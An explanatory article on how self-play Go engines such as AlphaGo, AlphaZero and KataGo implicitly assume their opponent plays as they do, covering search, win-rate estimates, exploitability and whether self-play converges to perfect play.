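# The assumption in self-play game engines that the opponent plays as they do

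## How Go engines learn by playing themselves

Go engines are computer programs that play the board game Go. The strongest belong to a line that began in 2016 with DeepMind's AlphaGo. They choose moves with neural networks and a look-ahead search, and they get most of their skill from self-play, which means training on games between copies of the same program. They also estimate their chance of winning from the position on the board. Go players, including professionals, use these estimates to study their own games.

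A player's chance of winning depends on the opponent. If an engine gives Black a 70 per cent chance, the figure could describe Black's prospects against a perfect player, the person across the board, or another copy of the engine, and these chances can be very different. Working out which opponent the estimate assumes takes some knowledge of Go, a little game theory, and an account of where the number comes from.

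### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Once placed, a stone stays where it is unless it is captured. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group and share their liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, which removes all of the group's stones from the board.

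Much of Go depends on whether a group can survive. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is safe, and players call it alive. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but can fill only one at a time, and a stone placed in either eye would have no liberties. A group is dead when the opponent can capture it whatever its owner does, even if its stones are still on the board. The rules of KataGo, an open-source engine discussed often below, also define a stricter category, "pass-alive", for groups that the opponent could not capture even if their owner never replied.

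A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores one point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds. White, who moves second, also gets a bonus called komi. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) gives 7.5 points as typical, and the half point prevents a draw. Stronger players sometimes give weaker ones handicap stones, which are free moves at the start.

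Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), a program scores KataGo's training games automatically and removes enemy stones only inside an area that is provably safe. A player who leaves a dead enemy stone uncaptured elsewhere can therefore lose territory.

### Perfect play and best responses

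Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so a result worth +1 to Black is worth −1 to White. It is also a game of perfect information, because both players can always see the whole position. Chess is too, but poker is not, because it has hidden cards.

Every position in such a game has a minimax value, the result it yields when both sides play perfectly. For noughts and crosses the value of the empty board is a draw. In symbols, let U(π₁, π₂) be the first player's expected result when the first player follows strategy π₁ and the second follows π₂. The minimax value is then

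max over π₁ of (min over π₂ of U(π₁, π₂)),

and, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes, taking the minimum and maximum in the opposite order gives the same answer. You could in principle find it by working backwards from finished games. In Go this is hopeless. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, put the game at roughly 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns, which makes about 250¹⁵⁰ possible sequences. Engines have to approximate.

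A best response is the strategy that does best against one particular opponent whose play is fixed, and it may do badly against anyone else. Rock-paper-scissors gives a simple example, although its players move simultaneously. If an opponent plays rock 60 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 20 per cent each, the best response is to always play paper. This wins 60 per cent of rounds and loses 20 per cent, for an average gain of 0.4 per round, and no other strategy does better. But it would lose every round to an opponent who always plays scissors.

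Exploitability measures how much more than the minimax value a best response wins against a given player, so a perfect player's exploitability is zero. The minimax value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, since a player who picks at random with equal odds breaks even on average against everybody. The rock-lover's exploitability is therefore 0.4. Nobody can compute exploitability for a Go engine, since the game has roughly 10¹⁷² positions. But any opponent that beats the engine more often than perfect play would allow gives a lower bound, and Wang and colleagues obtained one by training a program solely to beat KataGo.

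### What AlphaGo's networks learned

AlphaGo uses two types of network, and its successors kept both. A policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability of being chosen. A move's probability before any search is called its prior. A value network takes a position and estimates the game's result as a single number.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks in stages, starting with human games. Silver and colleagues took 30 million positions from an online Go server and trained a policy network to predict the expert's next move. On positions it had not seen, it picked the expert's move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result from other groups. They then had a copy of this network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, adjusting it after each game so that moves from won games became more likely and moves from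 lost games less likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.

The team trained the value network last. They had the improved policy network play itself about 30 million times, took one position from each game, and trained the value network to predict who had won. They took only one because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. When the team trained on complete human games instead, the network largely memorised outcomes, with an average squared error of 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. With one position per game, the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

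The paper states that the network would ideally estimate the value under perfect play. The team could not obtain that value, so they approximated it with the average result when their strongest policy plays both sides.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) recounts the match against Lee.

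### The self-play loop

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) then introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and learned by reinforcement alone, starting with only the rules. A few weeks later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, which applied a more general version of the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

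AlphaZero has one network that takes a position s and returns a list of move probabilities p and an expected result v. The network starts with random parameters, so its first games are nonsense, and it improves through a training loop.

On each turn the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead by growing a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The move probabilities p steer the search towards promising moves, and the value output estimates how good the resulting positions are. Each pass of the search through a position is a visit, and AlphaZero made about 800 passes per move. After the search, each candidate move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new set, π. This is usually better than p because it draws on the results of looking ahead. The program picks its move from π, then chooses the other side's move in exactly the same way. When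 the game ends, the rules determine the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.

Training then adjusts the network to make the following quantity small, summed over positions from these games:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty that discourages large parameters. The first term is the gap between the predicted and the actual result. The second, a sum over the legal moves a, shrinks as the network's own move probabilities approach those of the search. So the value output learns who won, and the policy output learns to copy the search.

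Suppose, to make up an example, that the network gives a capturing move a prior of 5 per cent, but the search finds that the capture works and spends 70 per cent of its visits on it. Training pushes the 5 towards the 70. The next search from a similar position starts with the better prior, wastes fewer visits and can look further down the good lines, which in turn gives the network something better to copy. Suppose also that v was 0.2 and the player to move went on to win. The squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the estimate. (Murphy's textbook version has the value output fit the search's own estimate of the position. In AlphaZero's original paper the target is the final result of the game.)

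Go engines differ in how recent a copy of themselves they face in self-play. AlphaGo Zero's self-play games came from the best version so far, and a new version replaced it only after winning 55 per cent of the games between them. Silver and colleagues dropped that test in AlphaZero, so the engine always plays both sides with its latest parameters. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, winning 60 games and losing 40.

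KataGo, the open-source successor that David Wu started in 2019, runs the same loop with far less computation. Its main training run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. It became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Part of the reduction came from resolving a conflict in the loop. Each game gives the value output only one noisy piece of information, a win or a loss, so that output benefits from many quick games, but the policy output needs deep searches to have anything worth copying. Wu had KataGo search thoroughly on about a quarter of turns and quickly on the rest, and used only the thorough turns as training data. He also had the network predict the final score and who would own each point of the board. If one misjudged corner loses a game, the network then gets a correction for that corner specifically.

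### What could count as a model of the opponent

People use the phrase "opponent model" loosely, and at least three different things go under it.

The simplest model of the opponent is the agent's own policy with the roles reversed, which is how Murphy describes self-play. In chess, this means giving the network the board with the two players' pieces swapped and having it choose a move. The opponent then becomes part of the learner's environment, which turns the game into a single-player problem, though one in which the learner's own policy determines the opponent's moves.

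An engine could also use a copy altered by a setting, where one network serves both sides but takes an extra input, such as how much more search one side has than the other. The network can then make different predictions for the two players with the same parameters. KataGo has an input of this kind.

The engine could instead have a model learned from another player's moves. The simplest version counts past moves, so if an opponent has played rock in 60 per cent of past rounds, it predicts rock with probability 0.6 in the next. More elaborate versions train a separate network on the other player's observed moves. Murphy's chapter on the subject reserves the term "opponent model" for this case and presents it as the alternative to self-play, although elsewhere the same book describes self-play as a way of modelling the opponent. Whether AlphaZero "has an opponent model" therefore depends partly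 on how the term is defined. A better test is whether any part of the engine predicts the opponent's moves and could predict them differently from the engine's own.

AlphaGo shows why the test should take this form. Its search took its priors from the network trained on human games, because this worked better in practice than using the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suspected that the variety of human moves was the reason. AlphaGo therefore contained a model learned from human play, but it fails the test because it used that model for both its own moves and its opponent's.

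The basic design treats the opponent as sharing the engine's own move preferences and judgement of positions. This is the copy assumption. AlphaZero's network receives the state of the board but no information about who is playing, so its input stays the same when the opponent is a human or a different program.

In an informal game against Fan Hui, AlphaGo predicted his reply to one of its moves by taking the answer its search had visited most. Fan Hui played a different move, but said afterwards that he preferred the predicted one. The assumption that he would play as AlphaGo does failed to predict his move, though it apparently found a better one. Errors of this kind may do little harm to an engine that only needs to play well. It remains unclear how far the assumption holds inside the search and in the win rate, and what happens when an opponent departs from it without making a mistake.

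## How the search chooses the opponent's replies

To evaluate a move, an engine has to predict how the opponent would reply. Under the copy assumption, it uses its own networks to do this. The search looks for the reply that is worst for the engine, rather than just taking one that the policy network rates as likely. Whether it finds that reply depends on how many visits it can make and how the networks direct them.

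### One pass of the search

The search tree starts from the position on the board, called the root. Silver and colleagues divide each pass into four steps.

1. Selection: starting at the root, the search chooses a move for the side to play, then a reply, and so on until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built.
2. Expansion: it adds the position it has reached to the tree, and the policy network gives each legal move there a prior.
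3. Evaluation: the value network estimates the result from the new position.
4. Backup: the search adds this estimate to the running average of every position it passed through on the way down.

If a position has averaged 0.10 over nine visits and the tenth returns 0.30, its average rises to 0.12. After the last pass, AlphaGo plays the root move with the most visits.

AlphaGo also evaluated positions with rollouts, in which a small, fast policy played both sides to the end of the game. AlphaGo gave the rollout result and the value network's estimate equal weight. The rollout policy chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network, but it picked the human expert's move only 24.2 per cent of the time. So the opponent in a rollout was also a copy of the player, though both were much weaker than the full policy network. AlphaZero and KataGo do not use rollouts.

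The opponent's replies come from the selection step, which uses a rule called PUCT. On the engine's own turn, the search picks the move c with the largest

V(c) + α P(c) √N / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average value the search has found below move c so far, from −1 (the engine loses) to +1 (it wins). P(c) is the move's prior, n(c) is the number of earlier visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position. The constant α, which is 1.1 in KataGo, sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second gives a bonus to moves with a high prior, which shrinks as the search visits them more.

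On the opponent's turn, according to the appendix in which Wang and colleagues set out the rule, the search picks the reply with the smallest

V(c) − α P(c) √N / (1 + n(c)).

Multiplying this by −1 gives the first formula again, with −V(c) in place of V(c). Only the sign of the value changes, because what is good for the engine is bad for the opponent. P(c) still comes from the engine's policy network, now applied to the board with the opponent to move, and V(c) still comes from the engine's value network.

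In the main text of the same paper, Wang and colleagues say that a self-play agent models its opponent by sampling moves from its own policy network. This description is looser than their formula, in which the search looks for the most damaging reply and uses the policy network to decide where to look first. The difference matters only when the replies have different values. Wu points out that if the values are all the same, the visits are roughly proportional to the priors, so a reply with a prior of 60 per cent gets about 600 visits in 1,000. In that case the imagined opponent plays like the engine's policy network. When the values differ, the visits drift towards whichever reply looks strongest.

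### A strong reply with a low prior

Suppose the opponent is to move, and the policy network gives the expected reply a prior of 0.95 and a strong but surprising reply a prior of 0.001. We ignore all other replies and assume that these two start with the same value.

Every early visit goes to the expected reply. After n visits, its bonus is α × 0.95 × √n / (1 + n), while the surprising reply, still untried, has a bonus of α × 0.001 × √n. The factors α and √n cancel, so the search first tries the surprising reply when 0.001 exceeds 0.95 / (1 + n), which happens after about 950 visits to this position. AlphaZero made only about 800 passes per move in the whole tree, so it would never have tried the reply.

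That calculation is generous, because many engines start untried moves at a lower value, on the theory that a move the network did not favour is probably worse. If the markdown is 0.05, the surprising reply needs its bonus to make up the difference:

0.0011 √n − 1.045 √n / (1 + n) > 0.05.

This takes about 3,700 visits. KataGo's actual reduction for untried moves is larger still. Wu sets it at 0.2 times the square root of the total prior of the moves already tried, or about 0.195 here, so the move gets its first visit after roughly 33,000 visits in total.

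The search's next steps depend on the value network. In the version without a markdown, suppose the network correctly rates the surprising reply as much better for the opponent, by 0.4. Almost all the next visits then go to that reply, but the position's average changes slowly because backup averages over all the visits instead of taking the lowest value. After 50 visits to the new reply, the average has moved by only 50/1,000 × 0.4 = 0.02, so the engine may keep rating the move that led there highly for some time after finding the refutation.

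Suppose the value network misjudges the position and rates the surprising reply 0.1 worse for the opponent than the expected one. The reply is just as strong as before, but by the same formula, the search doesn't visit it a second time until it has visited the position about 37,000 times.

Wu saw something like this in informal tests of KataGo's training. To help the engine discover unexpected moves, KataGo mixes random noise into the priors at the root, weighting the network's prior at 75 per cent and the noise at 25. The noise could lead the search to try a good move, but if the first evaluation was bad, the search did not return to it. Wu fixed this by making the search give a minimum number of visits to any root move it had visited at least once.

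The effect can be large. If the noise for our surprising reply is 0.1, its prior rises from 0.001 to about 0.026, and the search tries it after about 28 visits. In a search of 600 visits, Wu's rule would then guarantee it at least five visits. But the noise and the forced visits apply only at the root, which is the current position in the game, and not to replies deeper in the tree. In self-play, the other copy searches from the root on its own turn, and if its search finds the strong move there, training raises that move's prior for both sides. This can correct the blind spot if self-play games reach such positions often enough.

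### The imagined opponent searches less

Even when the opponent is a copy of the engine, the search simulates it as a weaker player. A real copy would choose its move using a full set of visits from its own root, but the simulated one gets only the visits that reach its position in the tree.

If the engine has 800 visits and the favoured move at every turn takes 60 per cent of the visits that reach that position, the search has 480 visits for choosing the opponent's first reply and about 173 for choosing its next, two moves further down. An actual copy of the engine would have 800 for each choice. At the edge of the tree there is no search left, and the opponent's likely replies come directly from the two networks. Wu notes that a search with few visits usually stays close to the priors, so the copy assumption is most literal deep in the tree, where visits are few.

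The same error affects the engine's own future moves, because the search gives them fewer visits than the engine will have when it actually chooses them. The two errors partly offset each other, but one can be larger. If one side has to find a single difficult move while the other has ten adequate ones, a shallow search disadvantages the first side much more.

An engine could run a full new search every time the imagined opponent has to move. Wang and colleagues did this in one version of their attack on KataGo, and it multiplied the computation by the size of the opponent's search. With 800 visits per search, one move would take about 640,000 visits instead of 800.

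### Does enough search remove the assumption?

Someone who knows game theory might object that the search does not model the opponent as a copy of the engine. On the opponent's turn, PUCT minimises the engine's result, and it could pick a move that no copy had ever chosen if that move turned out to be strong enough. With unlimited visits the search approaches the minimax value, which assumes a perfect opponent rather than a particular one. On this view, the priors only save time.

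The mathematics mostly supports this, in the limit. The classic result is for UCT, an older selection rule with an exploration bonus but no learned priors. *On Monte-Carlo tree search for deterministic games with alternate moves* (2017) credits Kocsis and Szepesvári with the proof that UCT converges, and Silver and colleagues cite the same work for the claim that MCTS approaches optimal play. PUCT should behave similarly, because its bonus for an untried reply grows with √N without limit, so any reply with a prior above zero eventually gets a visit. An inferior reply gets a shrinking share of the visits. If it is worse by a gap of Δ, it gets about αP√N / Δ visits. For a prior of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, this is 550 of the first 10,000 visits but only 5,500 of the first million, so its share falls from 5.5 per cent to 0.55. The average therefore approaches the value of the best reply.

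This works only if the game is finite, every legal move keeps a positive prior, and the number of visits is unlimited. With enough visits, the tree reaches finished games, whose results come from the rules, and the effect of the value network's mistakes shrinks toward zero.

No engine gets close to that point in a full game of Go. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (Chang, 2024) discusses a proof that the expected error of a suitably modified UCT shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations, so halving the error takes four times as many simulations. Chang calls this "dispiriting" and adds that, in the worst case, the time and memory UCT needs depend on the number of possible states. The proof applies to problems with a single decision-maker. For games, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) refers to worst-case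 results in which convergence is exponentially slow or worse. Worst cases may be rare, and the same work reports that UCT consistently beat ordinary minimax search in chess when neither used game-specific knowledge. Still, the theorems don't guarantee what a few thousand or even a few million visits will find.

In the earlier example, suppose the surprising reply is winning, but the value network rates it 0.1 too low until the opponent has played a second surprising move later in the same line. The search then needs about 950 visits to the first surprising reply before it can be expected to try the second. With a prior of 0.001 and that persistent gap, the original position would need about 7.5 billion visits. By the convergence argument, the search would eventually try the second move, but not within the time available in a game.

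The objection is right about what the search aims at, but the copy assumption still applies to the replies it can find. At any realistic number of visits, the engine assumes the opponent will play the strongest reply among those that its own priors lead it to search and its own value network rates as strong. More search reduces the dependence on the priors fairly quickly, but does much less to correct an error in the value network that persists many moves deep.

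### Lee Sedol's move 78

After losing the first three games of his 2016 match against AlphaGo, Lee Sedol won the fourth, in which he played White and wedged a stone into the centre at move 78. DeepMind's account of the match, published by Google, puts the chance of that move being played at 1 in 10,000. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, told BBC radio that AlphaGo had given a vanishingly small probability to Lee playing there. It is unclear from either account whether the probability was a prior or a result of the search, though a prior is the more natural reading.

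Even if so, the low prior may not have kept AlphaGo from considering the move, as it would in a simple case of the 950-visit problem. With a prior of 0.0001 against 0.95, and equal values, the first visit would come after about 9,500. AlphaGo's distributed version ran on 176 graphics processors when it played Fan Hui, and a search on that scale may well have reached this number. AlphaGo also played move 37 in game 2 itself, and DeepMind gives that move the same 1-in-10,000 chance of being played by a human. A tiny prior evidently didn't stop AlphaGo from finding a move at the root when the evaluations supported it.

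The events after move 78 point more towards misjudgement. In 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo*, Hassabis says that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 but detected it only around move 87. According to his messages, reposted in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI* (2016), the value network's estimate was about 70 per cent at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. Lee's stone was already on the board by move 79, so its prior no longer mattered. AlphaGo could spend its entire search on the resulting position and still rated it as winning. Low priors for Lee's later moves may have contributed, but if the search had tried move 78 beforehand, it would probably have dropped it as harmless.

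It's not clear that move 78 was objectively winning, either. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016), from the day of the game, a strong amateur reported that two commentators could not make the move work against correct answers. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (AI Sensei, 2020), a note from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead in the continuation. If that is right, a perfect player could have safely ignored the possibility of the move. AlphaGo couldn't find the correct answer once the move was played, so the wedge was strong against AlphaGo. But a search for the minimax value doesn't need to look for moves that work only against imperfect play.

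Lee's departures from AlphaGo's predictions usually did it no harm. *Challenge Match*, Fan's commentary on game 5 for DeepMind, repeatedly compares the moves Lee played with the ones AlphaGo preferred for him. AlphaGo favoured a quiet extension at move 17, the corner at move 31 and a different answer at move 43. Its win rate rose from 56 per cent after move 26 to 76 per cent at move 80, and it won. It predicted Lee's moves badly, mostly because it expected moves that it rated higher than the ones he played.

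The 1-in-10,000 figure for move 78 reflected how seldom human experts played such a move in such a position, because the version of AlphaGo that played Lee had a similar design to the published one, whose priors were trained on human games. In AlphaZero and KataGo, by contrast, a reply gets a low prior when the engine's earlier searches from similar positions gave it few visits.

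## What the predicted win rate measures

Under perfect play, Black's chance of winning a game of Go from any position would be either 100 or 0 per cent, because the half point in komi rules out draws. When a Go program gives Black a 70 per cent chance, the figure reflects mistakes by the players, the network's failure to distinguish won positions from lost ones, or, usually, both. These players are copies of the engine, because the value network learns from their games.

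### Three values of one position

Write π for the engine's way of playing and σ for some other player's. A position s then has at least three values:

- V*(s), the minimax value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly;
- V(π, π), the average result when the engine plays on from s against its copy;
- V(π, σ), the average result when the engine plays on from s against σ.

The rules of the game fix V*(s). V(π, π) changes as the engine trains, and V(π, σ) is different for every opponent.

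Take a made-up position in a game that allows draws. The engine can play a safe move, which draws (0), or set a trap. The trap loses (−1) if the opponent finds the one refutation and wins (+1) otherwise. If the opponent finds it with probability q, the trap's average result is

q × (−1) + (1 − q) × (+1) = 1 − 2q,

so the trap is better than the safe move whenever q is below one half.

| Opponent | Chance of finding the refutation | Average result of the trap |
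|---|---|---|
| Perfect player | 100% | −1.00 |
| Copy of a strong engine | 95% | −0.90 |
| Beginner | 20% | +0.60 |
| Copy of an engine with a blind spot | 1% | +0.98 |

The strong engine learns from playing copies of itself that the trap is worth −0.90, so it plays the safe move and draws. That is the right choice against a perfect player, but it gives up an average of 0.60 against the beginner, because the trap would have won 80 per cent of the time. A club player who checks the trap with this engine will see a win rate of 5 per cent and may drop a move that works very well at the club.

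The engine with the blind spot values the trap at +0.98, a win rate of 99 per cent, and plays it. That figure is accurate for games against copies of itself. But an opponent who knows the refutation wins every time, so playing the trap turns a draw into a certain loss. This error is more serious than the missed chance against the beginner, and it is harder to notice because the engine's record against itself looks excellent.

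Search moves these estimates only towards the minimax value. The strong engine's policy network will give the refutation a high prior, so a short search finds it and pulls the estimate from −0.90 towards −1, even further from the +0.60 that the trap earns against the beginner. In the other case, the copies already search before each move and still find the refutation only 1 per cent of the time, so a search of the same size will usually miss it too.

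### Why training aims at the result between copies

The value network sees only the results z of self-play games. If a position comes up in many of them, the average squared error of its estimate v splits into two parts:

average of (z − v)² = variance of z + (average of z − v)².

Training can change only the second part, which is smallest when v equals the average result. If 100 copies face the trap and 95 of them refute it, the average is (95 × (−1) + 5 × (+1)) / 100 = −0.90, and training moves the estimate towards that number. KataGo's network predicts the probability of a win, and Wu describes using a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one. That penalty is also smallest when the prediction equals the observed frequency of wins, here 5 per cent. The average would equal the true value of −1 only if every copy found the refutation.

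The copies in the training games are also weaker than the engine most people run. In KataGo's main training run, they searched up to 600 positions on thorough turns and 100 on quick ones, and these limits rose to 1,000 and 200 after two days. On a full-sized board, they drew an average of about the first 14 moves from the policy network without search, and they kept some randomness in later moves. So the value output forecasts a game between two somewhat random versions of KataGo. The win rate on the screen averages many such forecasts from positions further down the search tree.

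An engine could instead learn from one-step negamax backups, which *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) compares with AlphaZero's method. Negamax is minimax with the sign flipped at each turn, so a position's target is the best value that the player to move can reach in one move, according to the current network. The trap's target would become −1 as soon as the network correctly rated the position after the refutation, even if 99 copies in 100 overlooked the move. But any mistake the network makes about that next position also enters the target, whereas AlphaZero's z is the result of a finished game, determined by the rules.

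### Positions that copies reach

Training directly corrects the value network's predictions only for positions in the training data. KataGo's main run produced about 241 million training samples from 4.2 million games, a tiny fraction of all the positions in Go. The network has to generalise to the rest, and the training data helps most with positions similar to those that copies of the engine reach when they play each other.

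In noughts and crosses, researchers can check every position. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports that AlphaZero quickly learned to play optimally, but that many of its value estimates for legal positions were wrong. A noticeable cluster of estimates had a squared error above 1, which means that the network predicted a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one. Another cluster had a squared error above 3.5, which means that the network made the same mistake with an estimate above 0.87 in absolute value. These errors probably persist because good players never reach most of the positions, so training seldom corrects the estimates.

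Wu knew about this problem and made KataGo's self-play include moves it would not usually choose. In 5 per cent of games, the program generates between 3 and 10 random moves at an early point, evaluates each one once with the network, plays the best of them and adjusts komi to make the game fair. It also branches off at 2.5 per cent of positions to try an alternative move, so that the network gets data on how to refute moves a full search would not play. It draws 70 per cent of these alternatives from the policy network's own probabilities, 25 per cent from a flattened version of them, and 5 per cent from all legal moves with equal probability.

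These branches are rare. The program tries a move that the policy network rates as very unlikely mostly through the equal-chance draws, which happen at 0.025 × 0.05, or one in 800 positions. With 250 legal moves to choose from, it tries such a move about once in 200,000 positions. A quarter of the branches continue for one further move, so they mostly don't reach a refutation that takes ten moves to work. KataGo also uses the win rate from its own search as the training target for the branched positions instead of playing them out, so if the search overlooks the refutation, the target has the same error.

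KataGo also trains less on positions that it rates as decided. Once its estimate for the losing side has stayed below 5 per cent for five turns in a row, it finishes the game with smaller searches and keeps only some of the positions for training. At an estimate of 1 per cent, it keeps 28 per cent of them. This saves computation when the estimate is right. But if the estimate comes from a blind spot that lasts several turns, the supposedly losing copy searches less in the positions where a longer search might have found a saving move, and the network trains on fewer of them. AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo instead resigned such games, which would hide the mistake completely.

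Wu expected these randomisations to have little effect on KataGo's strength. He added them mainly for people who analyse their own games, in which both sides make moves that strong engines would not.

### Why a perfect player needs no opponent model

A perfect player has no need to know who it is playing. Let v be the minimax value of the game for the first player, and let π* be a strategy that reaches the maximum in its definition. The worst result that any opponent can inflict on π* is then v, so

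U(π*, π₂) ≥ v for every π₂.

This holds whether the opponent is a beginner or a program built solely to beat π*. The proof uses only the fact that one side's gain is the other's loss, so it requires no prediction of the opponent's moves.

The guarantee is a minimum, and a best response can often do better. A perfect player in the trap example would play safe against the beginner and draw. The guarantee is also useless in a position that is lost under perfect play, such as White's position at the start of most handicap games. Every move there has a value of −1, so minimax gives no reason to prefer one that is hard to answer.

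An imperfect engine with exploitability e is guaranteed only v − e against any opponent. For the engine with the blind spot, e is at least 1 in a game that starts from the trap position, because the informed opponent wins where perfect play would draw. Its self-play result of +0.98 does not reflect this weakness.

A player can have the full guarantee and still play badly in some positions. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis on game-playing algorithms, distinguishes a strategy that is optimal from the start of the game from one that is sub-game perfect, meaning optimal from every position. A strategy that is optimal only from the start may play very badly in positions that its own moves rule out. This would explain how AlphaZero could play noughts and crosses perfectly with so many wrong values. Those values do no harm in a match from the empty board, but a person who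 sets up an arbitrary position and asks for the win rate needs an engine with a sub-game perfect strategy.

### Whether self-play leads to perfect play

If self-play ended in perfect play, assuming that the opponent plays as the engine does would become harmless, since the engine would be assuming a perfect opponent. Murphy states that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, which in a two-player zero-sum game means that both play minimax strategies. Whether Murphy's claim is true depends on the kind of self-play.

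The classic positive result concerns fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. In each round, a player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors against its own history and opens with rock. Paper is the best reply in the second round, and again in the third, when the history is half rock and half paper. After that, scissors is just as good as paper. If the program switches whenever another move ties for best, it will have played rock once, paper twice and scissors three times after six rounds. After 300 rounds, the counts are 100, 101 and 99, close to the optimal mixture of a third each.

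Only the average strategy converges, though. In any round the program's current strategy is a single move, so an opponent who knows that move can always beat it. If the program replied only to its latest strategy instead of the whole history, it would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. AlphaZero plays with its latest network and doesn't average over all its earlier ones. KataGo comes a little closer to the averaged version because it trains on a window of recent games, which grew to about 22 million samples, but old games still drop out of the window.

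Wang and colleagues mention such convergence results as a reason to hope that self-play produces unexploitable players. Rock-paper-scissors differs from Go in that its players move at the same time, but *Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives a counterexample in which the players take turns and see everything. In a simplified version, the first player moves left or right, and the second player then has two replies, one that draws and one that loses, so perfect play ends in a draw.

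If the first player always goes left, the second player's best response must include the correct reply on the left, but it can include any reply on the right because the game never goes there. Suppose it includes the losing reply on the right. The first player's best response is then to go right and win. The second player corrects the reply on the right but may adopt the losing reply on the left, in which case the first player switches back. Each new strategy is a best response to the one before it, but the second player has a losing reply on one side at every stage.

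*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) notes that a process like this can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, but it is not guaranteed to converge. According to the thesis, the sequence does end in optimal play if every best response is also sub-game perfect. Murphy's statement therefore holds provided that the learner replies correctly even in positions its current opponent never reaches. This condition is the hardest for a value network trained on games between copies to meet, and KataGo's random branches are meant to approximate it.

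Real training doesn't exactly match either the proof or the counterexample, because AlphaZero makes small changes to a network and never computes a full best response. There is no particular reason for training to undo the correct reply on the left while it fixes the one on the right, but it could, because every position shares one set of parameters. The theory allows both outcomes, so it doesn't settle which kind of game Go is.

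### Does beating yourself mean getting better?

In self-play training, a win by version 11 over version 10 counts as progress against every opponent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) spell out this assumption in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. It is correct in a transitive game, where each player v has a rating f(v) and the expected result between v and w is f(v) − f(w), so a player who improves against one opponent improves against all of them. Elo ratings in chess and Go rest on a similar idea, with the rating difference converted into a probability of winning.

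The other extreme is a cyclic game, Balduzzi and colleagues' term for a game where a player's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. In their example, the disc game, each player is a point (v₁, v₂) on a disc, and its result against (w₁, w₂) is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. East, (1, 0), beats north, (0, 1), by 1. South beats east, west beats south, and north beats west. A self-play learner that starts in the north and keeps improving against its latest version travels clockwise round the disc and is back where it started after four improvements.

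Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of this general type is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, so the practical question is how large the cyclic part is. Matches within a group of players can't settle this, because the group may lack a player that would complete a cycle. Someone who has seen only rock and paper, for example, will conclude that paper is better. Similarly, if each KataGo version in a long line beats its predecessors, the game could be transitive, or it could contain a cycle whose missing member no version has ever played.

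Ratings can rise without much progress towards perfect play. In *Impartial Games (2022)*, Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, a game with a known exact solution in which players remove counters from heaps. With seven heaps, the agents' Elo ratings rose as training continued, even though the value network was barely better than chance at telling won positions from lost ones. Nim is an unusually bad case, because a single counter anywhere can reverse the result and neural networks have difficulty learning such patterns. It would be wrong to expect the same in Go, where most single stones matter less.

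*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) makes the best argument that Go is different. It suggests that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of about the same skill. The middle is wide because mediocre players have many styles that counter one another. Near the top there are fewer ways to play well, and the better player mostly wins. If this is right, an engine that starts self-play at a high enough level, or reaches one, will encounter little cycling.

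Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each of which beats the next, so the middle is very wide. In their construction, a strategy first places stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. It reads the opponent's number from the order of the opponent's stones, then plays to win or to lose according to a table fixed in advance. A player trying to win would not play this way, and the team places these strategies well below the top.

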